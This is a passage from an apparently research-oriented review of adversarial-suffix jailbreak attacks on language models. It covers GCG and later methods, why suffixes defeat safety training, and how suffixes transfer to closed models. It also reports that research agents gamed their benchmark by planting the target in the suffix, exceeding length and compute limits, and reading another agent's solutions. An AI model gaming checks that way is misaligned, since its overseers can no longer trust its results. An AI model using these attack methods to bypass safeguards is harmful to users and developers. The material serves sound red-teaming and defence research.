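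The algorithms did carry over to a quite different task, prompt injection, and to a model the agent had never worked on. The agent had not worked on prompt injection before either. The model, Meta-SecAlign-70B, is an open-weight model trained to resist such attacks. It receives the user's instruction and any outside material in separate parts of the prompt, and it should follow only the user's instruction. The researchers took 50 ordinary instructions and added an injection with a 20-token optimised suffix to the outside material. The attack succeeded if the model replied "Hacked" instead of doing what the user had asked. The best agent-written algorithms succeeded all 50 times, compared with 82 per cent for the best tuned earlier method.

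This is strong evidence that training a model to resist injections doesn't protect it from an attacker who has its weights. It is weaker evidence about attacks through a web page, because the researchers gave the model token sequences directly, without making sure that the tokeniser would reproduce them from text. In a separate run, agents also improved on earlier attacks against an open-weight model that screens messages for harmful content.

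### Old parts in new combinations

Version 82 combines ADC with a milder form of the gradient change from I-GCG-LSGM, and it sums the losses of its parallel searches instead of averaging them. Averaging shrinks each search's steps as the number of searches grows, so summing lets the agent change that number without also changing the step size. None of this is fundamentally new. The agent then tried 46 variants that differed only in their settings.

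Another agent, Kimi K2.6, independently found nearly the same algorithm and did about as well on Qwen. This may mean that the combination is the best available from the existing parts, or that it is easy to find. The agents tried many other combinations that failed. On Qwen's development targets, the same gradient change brought ADC's loss down to 0.54 but left PGD's at 8.66. The few new ideas were mostly ways to help a search that had stopped improving, such as replacing some tokens at random.

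The agents depended heavily on the library of earlier methods. In another experiment on Qwen, the researchers gave them only GCG and internet access. Claude's best loss during development was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the whole library. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. Without the library, Claude found probe sampling online and downloaded a small model to do the screening, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

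*Claudini* treats these results as a lower bound on what research agents can do. Each attempt was a complete attack run, whereas a human researcher would also examine partial results and work out why an attempt failed.

The agents also found ways to lower the score without improving the search. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 worked out that the ten target tokens would fit in the 15 input tokens and put the target itself into the starting suffix. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any real algorithm reached on Qwen. The researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the main comparison. On Meta-SecAlign, the shortcut did worse than the best tuned earlier method.

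Claude behaved similarly in one of the runs against the screening model. After about 95 attempts, it ran out of real improvements and made the suffix longer than the rules allowed. It also searched for lucky random starting points and began each run from the best suffix of the previous one, which got around the limit on computation. The loss during development fell from about 1.2 to 0.03, but the suffixes were no more effective on new requests. In the experiment without the library, GPT-5.5 discovered that a Claude agent was using the same computers, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers restarted the run from an earlier point.

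## Why suffixes work, and what the search should aim at

GCG raises the probability of a compliant opening, but a low loss doesn't guarantee a compliant reply. Understanding how a suffix gets past safety training helps in finding a better goal for the search. Researchers have studied the first tokens of the reply, the model's internal activations, and what the model attends to just before it replies.

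### The first few tokens of the reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1 per cent of the 330 harmful requests in their test set. To test how much such an opening matters, they used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply themselves, on the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. GPT-4 judged the base model's replies harmful for 68.6 per cent of requests without prefilling, and for 2.1 per cent when the reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal.

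Safety training could therefore appear to succeed by changing only the first few tokens. To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues fed harmful replies to chat models and their base versions and compared the two at each position. Their measure was the KL divergence, which sums over every possible next token $v$:

$$D = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

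Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply can start only with "I" or "Sure". If the chat model gives these words probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 1.34. If the two models give the same probabilities, the divergence is zero. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few positions of a harmful reply than later on, when the chat models' predictions were close to those of the base models.

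The training data may explain this. People who write example replies don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. When a model later trains on its own replies, it already refuses from the first word, so it rarely produces a harmful opening that training could penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which standard training barely changes predictions at late positions because the base model can already continue a long opening consistently.

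If safety training protects only the opening of a reply, an attacker who supplies a different opening should succeed. Qi and colleagues prefilled the start of a harmful reply, and Llama-2-7B-Chat then produced harmful content 42.1 per cent of the time with five prefilled tokens and 57.0 per cent with 40. Because they changed only the opening, the results show that it caused the harmful content. GCG produces such an opening indirectly, by changing the prompt so that the model writes the opening itself.

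They also trained the model further on 256 examples in which a harmful reply turns into a refusal after up to 100 tokens. Prefilling then succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and GCG's success on AdvBench fell from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent. About half of this training used plain refusals with no harmful opening, so the added depth may not explain the whole drop.

More recent training can still be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a staged version on three models. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 of the reply and made the models more resistant to prefilling.

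### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for something that controls refusal in a model's activations, the running vectors (one per token) to which each layer adds its output. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. They did this at every layer and at each position in the template that follows the request, and kept the difference that best controlled refusal in a separate test. If $\hat r$ is this difference scaled to length 1, the following step removes it from an activation vector $x$:

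$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

For example, if $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (0, 1)$, then $x' = (3, 0)$. Removing the direction at every layer and position largely disabled refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. These interventions show that the direction can cause refusal.

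The evidence about suffixes is weaker, because it comes from one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. Arditi and colleagues added the suffix to 128 harmful requests and measured the strength of the refusal direction at the last token before the reply. It fell almost to the level for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. This shows that the suffix suppressed the direction, but not that the suppression caused the jailbreak. Testing that would have required restoring the direction with the suffix still in place.

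Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, came closer to such a test. They used pairs of synthetic stories to find activation directions for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as honesty and deception. GCG suffixes shifted activations along the directions related to safety, and reversing the shift reduced harmful replies without making the models refuse more harmless requests.

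Refusal may also involve more than one direction. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama-2-7B's weights, attacks succeeded 79.9 per cent of the time without the developer's system prompt but only 22.6 per cent with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, although adding any of them had similar effects on behaviour. *Minionese* (2026) reviews two other challenges from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal.

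Arditi and colleagues saw the refusal direction collapse when suffixes were added, but they note that earlier work had found suffixes to have little effect on a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be true if harmfulness and refusal are represented separately, because a suffix could then stop the model from refusing a request it still represents as harmful.

### Attention to the suffix

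The refusal direction doesn't explain how a suffix can suppress it. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studies the markers that chat software adds between the user's text and the reply. A model can move information from one token to another only through attention, so the suffix must use attention to affect these markers.

One study generated 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimised on a single request, and selected 1,000 successful jailbreaks. Blocking attention from the suffix to the markers made nearly all of these jailbreaks fail, while blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text had much less effect. The study also ran the experiment in reverse, using 300 pairs of prompts that shared a request but differed in whether the jailbreak succeeded. Copying the attention outputs at the markers from the successful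 run into the failed one made most of the failures succeed. This is good causal evidence that the attack depends mainly on what reaches the markers.

The suffix does more than supply a compliant opening. When Ben-Tov and colleagues prefilled an affirmative opening and blocked attention from the suffix to the markers, more than 60 per cent of the jailbreaks still failed for most suffixes. If safety training affected only the opening, the suffix would be unnecessary once the model had begun to comply.

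To measure how strongly the suffix influences the last marker, they took the total attention output there, $Y$, and the part that comes from the suffix, $Y_S$:

$$\text{dominance} = \frac{Y_S \cdot Y}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

If $Y = (4, 2)$ and $Y_S = (3, 1)$, the suffix has a dominance of 0.7 and the rest of the prompt has 0.3. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other additions to the request, including handwritten jailbreaks. In one typical example, the request itself contributed almost nothing in the later layers.

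Some suffixes worked on many more requests than others, and those tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and the number of requests a suffix worked on peaked at 0.55, at layer 20. The pattern was similar when the researchers measured dominance only in attacks the model refused, so it wasn't just a by-product of success. This is only a correlation, and most of the analysis covers one small model, though the main patterns also appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

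*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides another reason to look at the markers. It found that when the markers that open the assistant's turn were inserted into the middle of a reply, the activations at those markers showed whether the content was harmful much more clearly than the activations at the reply's own tokens.

The three accounts fit together fairly well. A suffix may draw attention at the final markers away from the request, which weakens the refusal direction and lets the model begin to comply. Safety training then does little to stop it from continuing. Arditi and colleagues saw part of this chain in Qwen, where the eight attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. But none of these studies tested the whole chain in one model, and the prefilling results show that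 a suffix can also affect the response after its opening.

### When a lower loss doesn't help

A fixed opening is a risky target if a model can begin to comply and then stop. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and labelled the replies by hand, counting only complete, realistic answers as successes. About 90 per cent of the attacks failed. Llama 2 mostly refused outright. Gemma 2 rarely refused, but it often gave the target opening and then stopped or wrote something useless. One reply to a question about planting a bomb on a plane began as the attacker wanted but then explained how to choose and water seeds.

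Attacks that reached a lower loss produced fewer refusals but more of these useless replies, and the failure rate stayed above 80 per cent. When Zhu and colleagues prefilled the target opening, which is equivalent to reducing the loss to zero, the success rate was not much higher. Even a perfect search for this target would therefore probably fail on most of their requests.

A low average loss can also hide a high loss on the first token. The table gives invented losses for two suffixes on a ten-token target.

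| Suffix | Loss on "Sure" | Loss on each later token | Average loss | Probability of starting with "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 5% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 67% |

GCG would choose suffix A, even though the model will rarely start with "Sure" when given it. With suffix B, the model usually starts by complying, even if its next words vary. *AmpleGCG* (2024) found the same problem as with A in low-loss suffixes that failed on Llama 2. The first token had a much higher loss than the rest, and the model tended to open with a refusal. Lower-loss suffixes still succeeded more often overall, so the loss was informative. *Don't Say No* (2024) tested 50 suffixes from every 25th step of a GCG run, and the most effective one didn't have the lowest loss.

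Running the search for longer may not help either. Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, tracked searches for one suffix to use on many requests to Llama-3-8B. GCG's loss kept falling throughout 500 steps, but its success rate hardly rose after about step 350. Xiao's method, TACS, scores each candidate suffix by

$$E = L_{\text{now}} + \beta L_{\text{first}} - \gamma \Delta$$

where $L_{\text{now}}$ is the usual loss, $L_{\text{first}}$ is the loss on the start of the target, and $\Delta$ estimates how much the next step could improve the candidate. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of the added terms. A further correction keeps the search from relying too heavily on this score.

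TACS optimised a suffix on 20 requests and tested it on 200. Its success rate was 96.0 per cent on Llama 3, compared with 20.5 per cent for GCG, and 77.8 per cent on Llama 2, compared with 30.8 per cent for GCG. Without the look-ahead term $\Delta$, TACS still reached 80.5 per cent on Llama 3, so GCG's lack of look-ahead probably explains only part of its lower success rate.

### Choosing a better opening

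The simplest remedy is to keep the GCG loss but change the target string. Llama 3 usually starts its answers with "Here" rather than "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues replaced "Sure, here" with "Here" in the targets, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often.

Their method, AdvPrefix, chooses openings separately for each request and model. The candidates come from "uncensored" models, most of which had safety training until someone trained them further to stop refusing. The program prefills each candidate to see how often the target model continues with a complete harmful answer, and it also measures how likely the model is to produce the opening before any optimisation. These two criteria often conflict, because a longer opening commits the model more firmly but is harder to elicit. AdvPrefix picks the candidates with the best weighted combination. It can also aim at a set $Y_p$ of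 several openings at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sum_{y \in Y_p} p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including the suffix. If two openings each have a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20 when only one is a target and 0.51 when both are. The search no longer has to push the model towards one wording when another would do equally well.

The table shows the percentage of successful attacks with 20-token suffixes.

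| Model | Usual target | One chosen opening | Four chosen openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.8 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.2 | 42.0 | 40.0 |

Longer suffixes helped mainly with the better targets. Doubling the length to 40 tokens raised success on Llama 3 from 54.6 to 69.7 per cent with one chosen opening, but only from 12.8 to 16.4 per cent with the usual target. On Gemma 2, the usual target did slightly worse with the longer suffix. Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to choose the openings and to score the attacks, which could inflate the results, but the improvements held with three other judges.

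*Guiding not Forcing* (2025) also argues that the usual target contains unnecessary constraints. Removing them raised success on Llama-3-8B from 31.5 to 85.2 per cent, but the same method reached only 61.5 per cent on that model in Xiao's tests. Published results for GCG vary even more. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists success rates from 23.7 to 88 per cent for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench.

### Rewarding whole replies

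A search can avoid fixed targets by having the model write replies and a judge score them. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give an example of why this might help. A GCG suffix made Gemma 1.1 produce the target opening with a probability above 60 per cent, but the reply that followed was harmless. They propose to maximise the average reward over the replies $y$ that the model might give:

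$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\left[\text{Reward}(y, x)\right]$$

The reward is a judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the reply is to be harmful. The program can't check every possible reply, so it works with up to four: one that starts with the usual target, a random one, the one the model gets by always choosing the most likely next token, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. At each step, the search tries to increase

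$$\sum_i \left(R_i - \bar R_{-i}\right) \log p(y_i \mid x)$$

where $R_i$ is the reward for reply $y_i$ and $\bar R_{-i}$ is the average reward for the others. If three replies score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, their weights are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.3. The search makes the first reply more likely and the other two less likely. (The full method also adjusts the weights for cases where all the replies are harmful or all are harmless.)

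Geisler and colleagues tested this on 200 HarmBench requests with GCG and with PGD, their earlier method, which searches over mixtures of tokens. Success rates are percentages.

| Model | GCG, fixed target | GCG, reward | PGD, fixed target | PGD, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
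| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

With GCG, the same judge supplied the rewards and scored the final replies, so some suffixes may have exploited its mistakes. But success also rose on every model with PGD, where a different judge guided the search, so the gains probably don't come only from exploiting one judge's mistakes.

The choice of replies mattered a great deal. On Llama 3, adding a random reply to the fixed target made no real difference. Adding harmful replies found during the search raised the success rate to 56 per cent, and adding the model's most likely reply as well raised it to 73 per cent. In another test on Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues replaced tokens at random, without gradients, and used the rewards only to choose among the results. This beat ordinary GCG by a large margin, so a better goal for selecting candidates evidently helped more here than a gradient for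 proposing them.

The reward also raised success from 2 to 23 per cent against a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence built on internal activations. Success reached 50 per cent when the search started from harmful replies that the attack had already obtained from the undefended model, though this test covered only requests with such replies. The ordinary loss with AdvPrefix's openings reached 14 per cent.

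### Aiming at the model's internal state

The research on attention and refusal suggests goals for the search that don't depend on the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the suffix to the final markers. They still optimised each suffix on one request, and the extra term added no computation. The average share of other requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2 to 20.9 per cent on Gemma-2-2B, from 2.1 to 9.5 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 35.1 to 38.6 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is stronger evidence that attention helps a suffix work on many requests than the correlation is, because they deliberately increased the attention.

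Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, dropped the target string altogether and searched for suffixes that suppress the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B. They call the method Activation-Guided GCG. One version makes the direction as weak as possible at a single layer and position. Another does so at all $L$ layers and all $P$ positions, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{LP}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\left(h_p^{(\ell)} \cdot \hat r\right)^2$$

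where $h_p^{(\ell)}$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and position $p$. They also tried three other versions, such as one that covers all positions at a single layer. Each search ran for 200 steps and produced one suffix for all requests. The table gives success rates, in per cent, by three measures. The first counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase, and the other two use models as judges.

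| Attack | No refusal phrase | LlamaGuard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| One layer and position | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| All layers and positions | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Refusal direction removed from the model | 98 | 54 | 62 |

Cakar and colleagues conclude that suppressing refusal everywhere works better than suppressing it at one point, and that refusal is probably spread across the model. The refusal-phrase count supports this, but it is a poor measure here because it counted 39 per cent of replies as successes when there was no suffix, although neither judge rated any of them harmful. The judges' scores favour different versions, and the differences are only three percentage points. At least with 200 steps on this model, suffixes that targeted the refusal direction were far less effective than changing the activations directly. By both judges' scores,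 almost none of the replies produced with suffixes were harmful, while removing the direction from the model produced harmful replies to more than half of the requests.

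## When a suffix works on other requests and other models

GCG's basic search finds a suffix for one request on one model. Some suffixes are universal and work on many requests, and some transfer to models they weren't optimised against. A suffix can have either property without the other. It might work on every request to Llama 2 and on none to GPT-4, or on the same single request to both. A suffix with both properties is the most dangerous kind, since one person with the right hardware can find it and anyone can paste it into a closed chatbot. (The *Claudini* agents' algorithms carried over to new models in a different sense, because they still had to run a new search on each one.)

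### One suffix for many requests

To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues run the GCG loop on $m$ requests at once. Each request $j$ has its own target string and therefore its own loss $\mathcal{L}_j$, and the search looks for the suffix $s$ that minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}_j(s)$$

At each step, the program computes a gradient for every request, scales each gradient to length 1 and adds them up. It uses the sums to fill the shortlists, tests 512 candidates on all the requests and keeps the one with the lowest total loss.

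The scaling keeps one request from dominating the search. Suppose, with invented numbers, we have two requests and two replacement tokens, P and Q. The slopes for P and Q are −8 and −6 on the first request, and 0.6 and −0.8 on the second. Adding each token's slopes gives −7.4 for P and −6.8 for Q, so P ranks first even though the gradient predicts that it will make the second request harder. The first gradient has length 10 and the second has length 1. Scaling changes the first to −0.8 and −0.6 and leaves the second as it was, so the sums become −0.2 for P and −1.4 for Q. Now Q ranks first, and the gradient predicts that it will help with both requests.

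The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix succeeds on all those already included. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than using every request from the start. It also reduces computation in the early steps, since testing the candidates takes 512 forward passes per step with one request and 12,800 with 25.

A suffix that GCG optimised on 25 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 88 per cent of those requests and on 84 per cent of 100 new ones. AutoPrompt, run on the same 25 requests, reached 35 per cent on the new ones, though both methods reached 98 per cent on Vicuna-7B. GCG's 84 per cent is surprising because suffixes optimised for single requests to Llama 2, each tested on the request it was optimised for, had succeeded only 56 per cent of the time.

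The universal search used far more computation, but this can't be the whole explanation. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, ran an ordinary GCG search for each of 50 AdvBench requests and then tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, the suffixes worked 34 per cent of the time on the requests they were optimized for, while the best single suffix worked on 88 per cent of all the requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2 and 18 per cent. The best suffix's success rate is inflated because Huang and colleagues chose it using the same 50 requests. But even the average suffix succeeded more often across all the requests than the suffixes did on their own requests.

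Huang and colleagues suggest three reasons and tested them in part. First, GCG usually ends far from the best possible suffix, and its results depend heavily on the random seed, so an attacker who makes 50 suffixes and picks one benefits from luck. Second, some requests produce better suffixes than others, and this difference held up over ten seeds. Third, the usual loss may be a poor guide, so a search aimed directly at a request can get stuck on a suffix that works less well for that request than one found for a different request.

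### What makes a suffix work widely

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict success on other requests. They generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four open-weight models, and tried every suffix on every request. For each pair they measured how far the suffix moved the model's activations away from the refusal direction $v$. If $a$ is the activation vector at the end of the request alone and $a'$ is the vector with the suffix added, the push is

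$$\text{push} = a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$$

They also measured how far the suffix moved the activations at right angles to $v$. If $v = (0, 1)$, $a = (3, 4)$ and $a' = (5, 1)$, the push is 3 and the sideways shift is 2.

The push was the best predictor on three of the four models. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen-2.5-3B and by about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. On Vicuna-13B, how strongly the request alone activated the refusal direction predicted success better than the push did. The sideways shift had a smaller effect, positive on two models and negative on the other two. Similarity of meaning between the old and new requests explained less than 5 per cent of the variation on every model, so a suffix found for a request about fraud is not much more likely to work on another fraud request than on one about something else.

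These are correlations, so Ball and colleagues also added a term to GCG's loss that rewards the push. On Llama 3.2, the share of request–suffix pairs that succeeded rose from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent at the best setting, but it fell below 1.4 per cent when they gave the reward too much weight. This supports the idea that the push helps cause success. The 1.4 per cent starting rate also shows that an ordinary GCG suffix rarely works on other requests to a model that is hard to attack.

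### The 2023 transfer results

Attacks had already transferred between language models. Triggers that Wallace and colleagues found using a small GPT-2 also worked on a larger one, and about half of a set of three-token prompts that Jones and colleagues optimised on GPT-2 also worked on OpenAI's davinci-002. The new question in 2023 was whether a suffix would transfer to a closed model trained to refuse.

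Zou and colleagues extended the sum of losses to cover several models as well as several requests. The models have to share a tokeniser, because gradients over different vocabularies can't be added. The researchers optimised two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and a third on these two models and two sizes of Guanaco, a related model. Each search used 25 requests. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests to five closed models. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

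| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain instruction to start with a compliant phrase | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
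| Ensemble | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The ensemble row gives the highest rates, but no single suffix achieved them. For each request, Zou and colleagues tried the three suffixes and the joined version, and counted a success if any of the four worked. This fairly measures what an attacker could do with four attempts, but not how universal any one suffix is. The criterion for PaLM-2 was even looser, because they sampled eight replies per prompt and counted a success if any reply was harmful. With four prompts, that makes up to 32 replies per request. If each of 32 replies had an independent 3 per cent chance of being harmful, about 62 per cent of requests would get at least one harmful reply.

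Joining the suffixes into one string greatly raised the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 but slightly lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long string and replied with a request for clarification. The suffixes also worked on several open models from other developers, with success close to 100 per cent on some. They worked even when the target's tokeniser split the string into completely different tokens.

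A longer search didn't always produce a suffix that transferred better. In the run on four models, success on closed models rose over the first half of the 500 steps and fell over the second half, although the loss on the source models did not go back up. Zou and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting: later token swaps exploit details of the source models that other models don't share.

### Suffixes that didn't transfer

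In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) disputed that transfer is reliable. The 2024 version was titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They tried GCG suffixes on 13 open models and got inconsistent results. Transfer was especially unreliable among models trained with preference alignment. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example refusals were very easy to attack, and most suffixes found on them also worked on new requests from five domains.

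Many suffixes failed even on the model used in the search. Meade and colleagues gave each search 24 hours, and two of the three suffixes they optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat didn't work on any of the requests used in the search. A suffix that fails on the model it was optimised on is unlikely to succeed on another, so some of the failed transfers may reflect a weak search rather than a real difference between models. Those transfers still fail for an attacker using GCG, but a better search could find suffixes that work.

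### Transfer from one request and one model

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that changing the goal of the search can help a great deal. They suspected that their few widely effective suffixes worked by switching off refusal in general and not by forcing one particular opening. Their method, IRIS, aims for this directly. For a request $q$, a suffix $s$ and a target reply $y$, it minimises

$$-(1-\beta)\log p(y \mid q, s) + \beta \sum_{h} (\hat r \cdot h)^2$$

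The first term is GCG's usual loss. The second penalises activity along the refusal direction $\hat r$, summed over the activation vectors $h$ at the last input token in every layer. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms, and 0.75 worked best. The target is the reply the model gives when Huang and colleagues remove the refusal direction from its activations, rather than the usual "Sure, here is". Changing the target raised success on Llama 3 from 50 to 58 per cent. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 2 per cent of the same requests.

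Each IRIS suffix is found using one request and one model, Llama-3-8B. Huang and colleagues made 50 suffixes, chose the best and tested it with 50 new AdvBench requests on models not used in the search. They combined IRIS with two search methods, GCG and AutoDAN. AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm that starts from a handwritten jailbreak. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for the best suffix from each method.

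| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| IRIS with GCG | 22 | 22 | 30 | 86 |
| AutoDAN | 56 | 60 | 14 | 72 |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | 76 | 86 | 52 | 90 |

Huang and colleagues' abstract gives the last row's 76 per cent for GPT-4o, but much of that depends on the human writing in AutoDAN, which reached 56 per cent without IRIS. The fully automatic token search reached 22 per cent, or 11 of the 50 requests, still a large gain over GCG's one. The AutoDAN version also worked on reasoning models of the time, with rates of 54 per cent on OpenAI's o1-mini, 66 per cent on its o3-mini and 90 per cent on DeepSeek's model.

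The handwritten start wasn't always an advantage. Against a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, IRIS with GCG succeeded 74 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for IRIS with AutoDAN. This transfer was easier because the protected model is a modified copy of the one used in the search.

The results are consistent with those of Meade and colleagues, since both groups found that ordinary GCG suffixes transfer poorly from models that are hard to attack. Trying more suffixes helped only on the weakest target. When a request counted as a success if any of the 50 GCG suffixes worked, the success rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 20 to 70 per cent, but the rate on GPT-4o stayed at 2 per cent. IRIS transferred better because its search had a different objective, but its GCG version still worked on only 8 per cent of requests to Llama 2, compared with 82 per cent or more on Vicuna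 and two Mistral models.

### Why a suffix transfers

Zou and colleagues suggested that their success rates were high on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. This made Vicuna in effect a distilled copy of ChatGPT, meaning a model trained to imitate another model's outputs. Attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer well from distilled copies. If so, Claude 2 might have resisted the suffixes because Vicuna had not learned from Claude, rather than because Claude 2 was more robust.

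A natural test of this explanation is to optimise a suffix on models trained to imitate Claude. Zou and colleagues optimised one on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs, and it transferred better than their other suffixes. But they report this result as an average over several closed models, so it doesn't show whether the suffix worked better on Claude in particular, as the explanation predicts.

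Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested a broader idea, that jailbreaks transfer between models that represent text in similar ways. They compared 20 open-weight models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly, and checked how far two models' lists agreed. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, the similarity is

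$$\frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

Two models that shared 60 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt would score 60/140, or 0.43. Because the prompts are harmless, the score doesn't depend on how the models refuse.

They then applied 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. For each pair of models, they measured how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would work on the other. The prediction was never poor between very similar models, and it was sometimes good between less similar ones. The relationship between similarity and prediction quality was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

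To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more similar. They trained a student model on a target model's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, and on the student's own refusals of harmful ones so that it would keep refusing. When Qwen-2.5-14B learned from Gemma-2-27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which is like going from 44 to 59 shared neighbours out of 100. After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the target in all three pairs of models they tried. GCG suffixes optimised on the student after the training also worked better on the target than those optimised before it.

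This also supports Zou and colleagues' explanation, since Vicuna learned from ChatGPT in much the same way. It also means an attacker could improve transfer to a closed model without sending that model a harmful request. The experiment is weaker evidence that internal similarity is the cause, because the training may also have changed the student in other ways. The rise in transfer didn't closely follow the rise in similarity, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer.

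Similarity also can't explain why transfer is often one-sided, because the similarity between two models is the same in both directions. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B transferred to Qwen-2.5-3B, but suffixes from Qwen rarely worked on Llama. A likely reason is that Llama 3.2 was harder to attack, so a suffix that succeeded there had to be strong, while Qwen was easier to attack with any suffix. Angell and colleagues also found that a prompt's strength on the source model matters for transfer, but they averaged the two directions for each pair of models, which hides this kind of imbalance.

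Transfer also depends on the type of attack. The 2026 version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al.) reports that jailbreaks that give the model a persona transfer far more often than those that put the request in a cipher. Models learn similar things about ordinary language, whereas a cipher may exploit a quirk of one model. Optimised suffixes probably fall between the two. Zou and colleagues noticed, anecdotally, that suffixes optimised on several requests and models more often contained fragments that read like instructions about how to begin the reply.

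*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* uses a related idea to explain why optimised images, which worked well in Carlini and colleagues' experiments, mostly fail on other models. Every model receives the same text, but each converts an image into internal vectors in its own way. An attack on those vectors transfers only if the models' internal geometries match. But a shared input format can't be enough, because Meade and colleagues' suffixes were text and still didn't transfer.

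### Closed models in 2026

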